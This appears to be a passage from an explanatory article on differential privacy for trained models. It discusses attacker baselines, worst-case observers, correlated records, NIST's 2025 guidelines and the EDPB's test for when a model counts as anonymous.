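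The result also depends on who sets the baseline. Kulynych and colleagues suggest using the prevalence of HIV for an attacker with no particular target, and a prediction from the patient's demographics for one who has researched the patient. They warn that an organisation could choose an unrealistically low baseline to make its release look safe. To avoid this, a developer can report the largest rise possible at any baseline, which is the total variation distance discussed in the second section. For the clinic, it is 38.3 percentage points.

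The baseline already includes everything the observer can infer from other people's records. If those records show that smokers like Alice usually develop lung disease, her baseline is high before her own record is used. The formula limits what the observer gains from the target's record on top of those inferences, but it doesn't limit the inferences themselves.

### Whether the worst-case observer is realistic

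These limits are designed to hold against an observer who knows every record but one. *Differential privacy with partial knowledge* (2019) argues that this assumption often greatly overstates what real attackers know, and that the excess noise makes results less useful. Humphries and colleagues also call this observer unrealistically strong, and doubt that testing against it reveals much about real attacks. In the third section, hiding the other patients' values cut the clinic's effective μ from 1 to 0.33, so the assumption can make a large difference.

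The main reason to keep the worst-case observer is that attackers may learn more after a model is published, for example when another database leaks, and the organisation can't take the model back. Kulynych and colleagues note that the worst-case analysis also covers attackers who can add their own records to the training data. Tschantz and colleagues object to calling the observer's knowledge an assumption of differential privacy. The guarantee describes what the algorithm does, and the observer's knowledge matters only when someone asks what a person could learn from the output.

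Kulynych and colleagues also argue that protecting a record against the best-informed observer protects it against all the others. This is true for detecting whether a particular record is present, since an observer can always ignore extra knowledge, but not always for facts that several records share. Suppose Ada and her two children are in the survey and all have the same status. Their shared status shifts the sum by 3, and an observer who knows none of the three values can determine Ada's status with 93.3% accuracy. The formula's limit of 84.1% for a single record doesn't apply here because her children's records change with her status.

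Definitions that rely on the observer's ignorance can also fail when records are related. *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, a thesis on such definitions, discusses one that counts an output as safe if someone without the target's record could have simulated it. If every record in a database has an exact duplicate, someone without the target's record can recreate the whole database by copying the duplicate, so publishing it unchanged counts as private under this definition. *Differential privacy with partial knowledge* proposes a criterion to prevent problems of this kind.

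The worst-case observer seems better for deciding how much noise to add, because the relaxed guarantees in the fourth section can fail after a second release. A more realistic observer is useful for explaining today's risk to patients, as long as the explanation includes what that observer is assumed not to know. Both choices still require looking for related records.

### What official guidance asks for

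The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the final version of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) in March 2025, replacing a draft from December 2023. In its announcement, NIST (2025) describes differential privacy as a technology that quantifies the risk to individuals when their information appears in a dataset. The agency wrote the guidelines for people of all backgrounds, including policy makers.

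The guidelines are advice, not a legal limit on ε. Four months after their final version, Kulynych and colleagues still found few established rules for choosing ε and δ, and noted that people often follow contradictory ones. In deep learning, for example, many treat any ε below 10 as acceptable. Under the accuracy cap in the second section, an observer could be right more than 99.99% of the time at an ε of 10.

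European regulators ask instead whether a model still contains personal data. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, says that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that regulators should decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are both "insignificant", taking into account all the means that the model's owner or others are reasonably likely to use. The first is the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods. The second is the likelihood that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, intentionally or not.

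The legal test for anonymity overlaps with measured privacy loss but isn't the same. Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's guidance on AI models and data protection* lists membership inference among the methods a developer should consider, so a successful attack could count against a claim of anonymity. A failed attack is weaker evidence, for the reasons in the previous section. The test also concerns people, while most values of ε apply to single records, so a model with a small ε could still reproduce a patient's details that appear in fifty documents.

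The EDPB's test for whether a model is anonymous covers the people whose data was used to train it. If Alice's data wasn't used, she could still object to what the model reveals about smokers, but her objection wouldn't affect whether the model counts as anonymous.

IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* notes that the opinion builds on European anonymisation guidance from 2014, which the EDPB may be due to update. Anyone relying on the test should check whether the guidance has been updated.

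A proved μ can support an argument that extraction is unlikely. If μ is 0.5 for all of a patient's records, an attacker has at most a 1 in 52 million chance of recovering that patient's random nine-digit number, which most people would probably call insignificant. For a diagnosis with a 50% prior probability, the same μ allows the attacker's accuracy to rise from 50% to as much as 69.1%. Whether that increase is insignificant is a legal judgement that may depend on the diagnosis.
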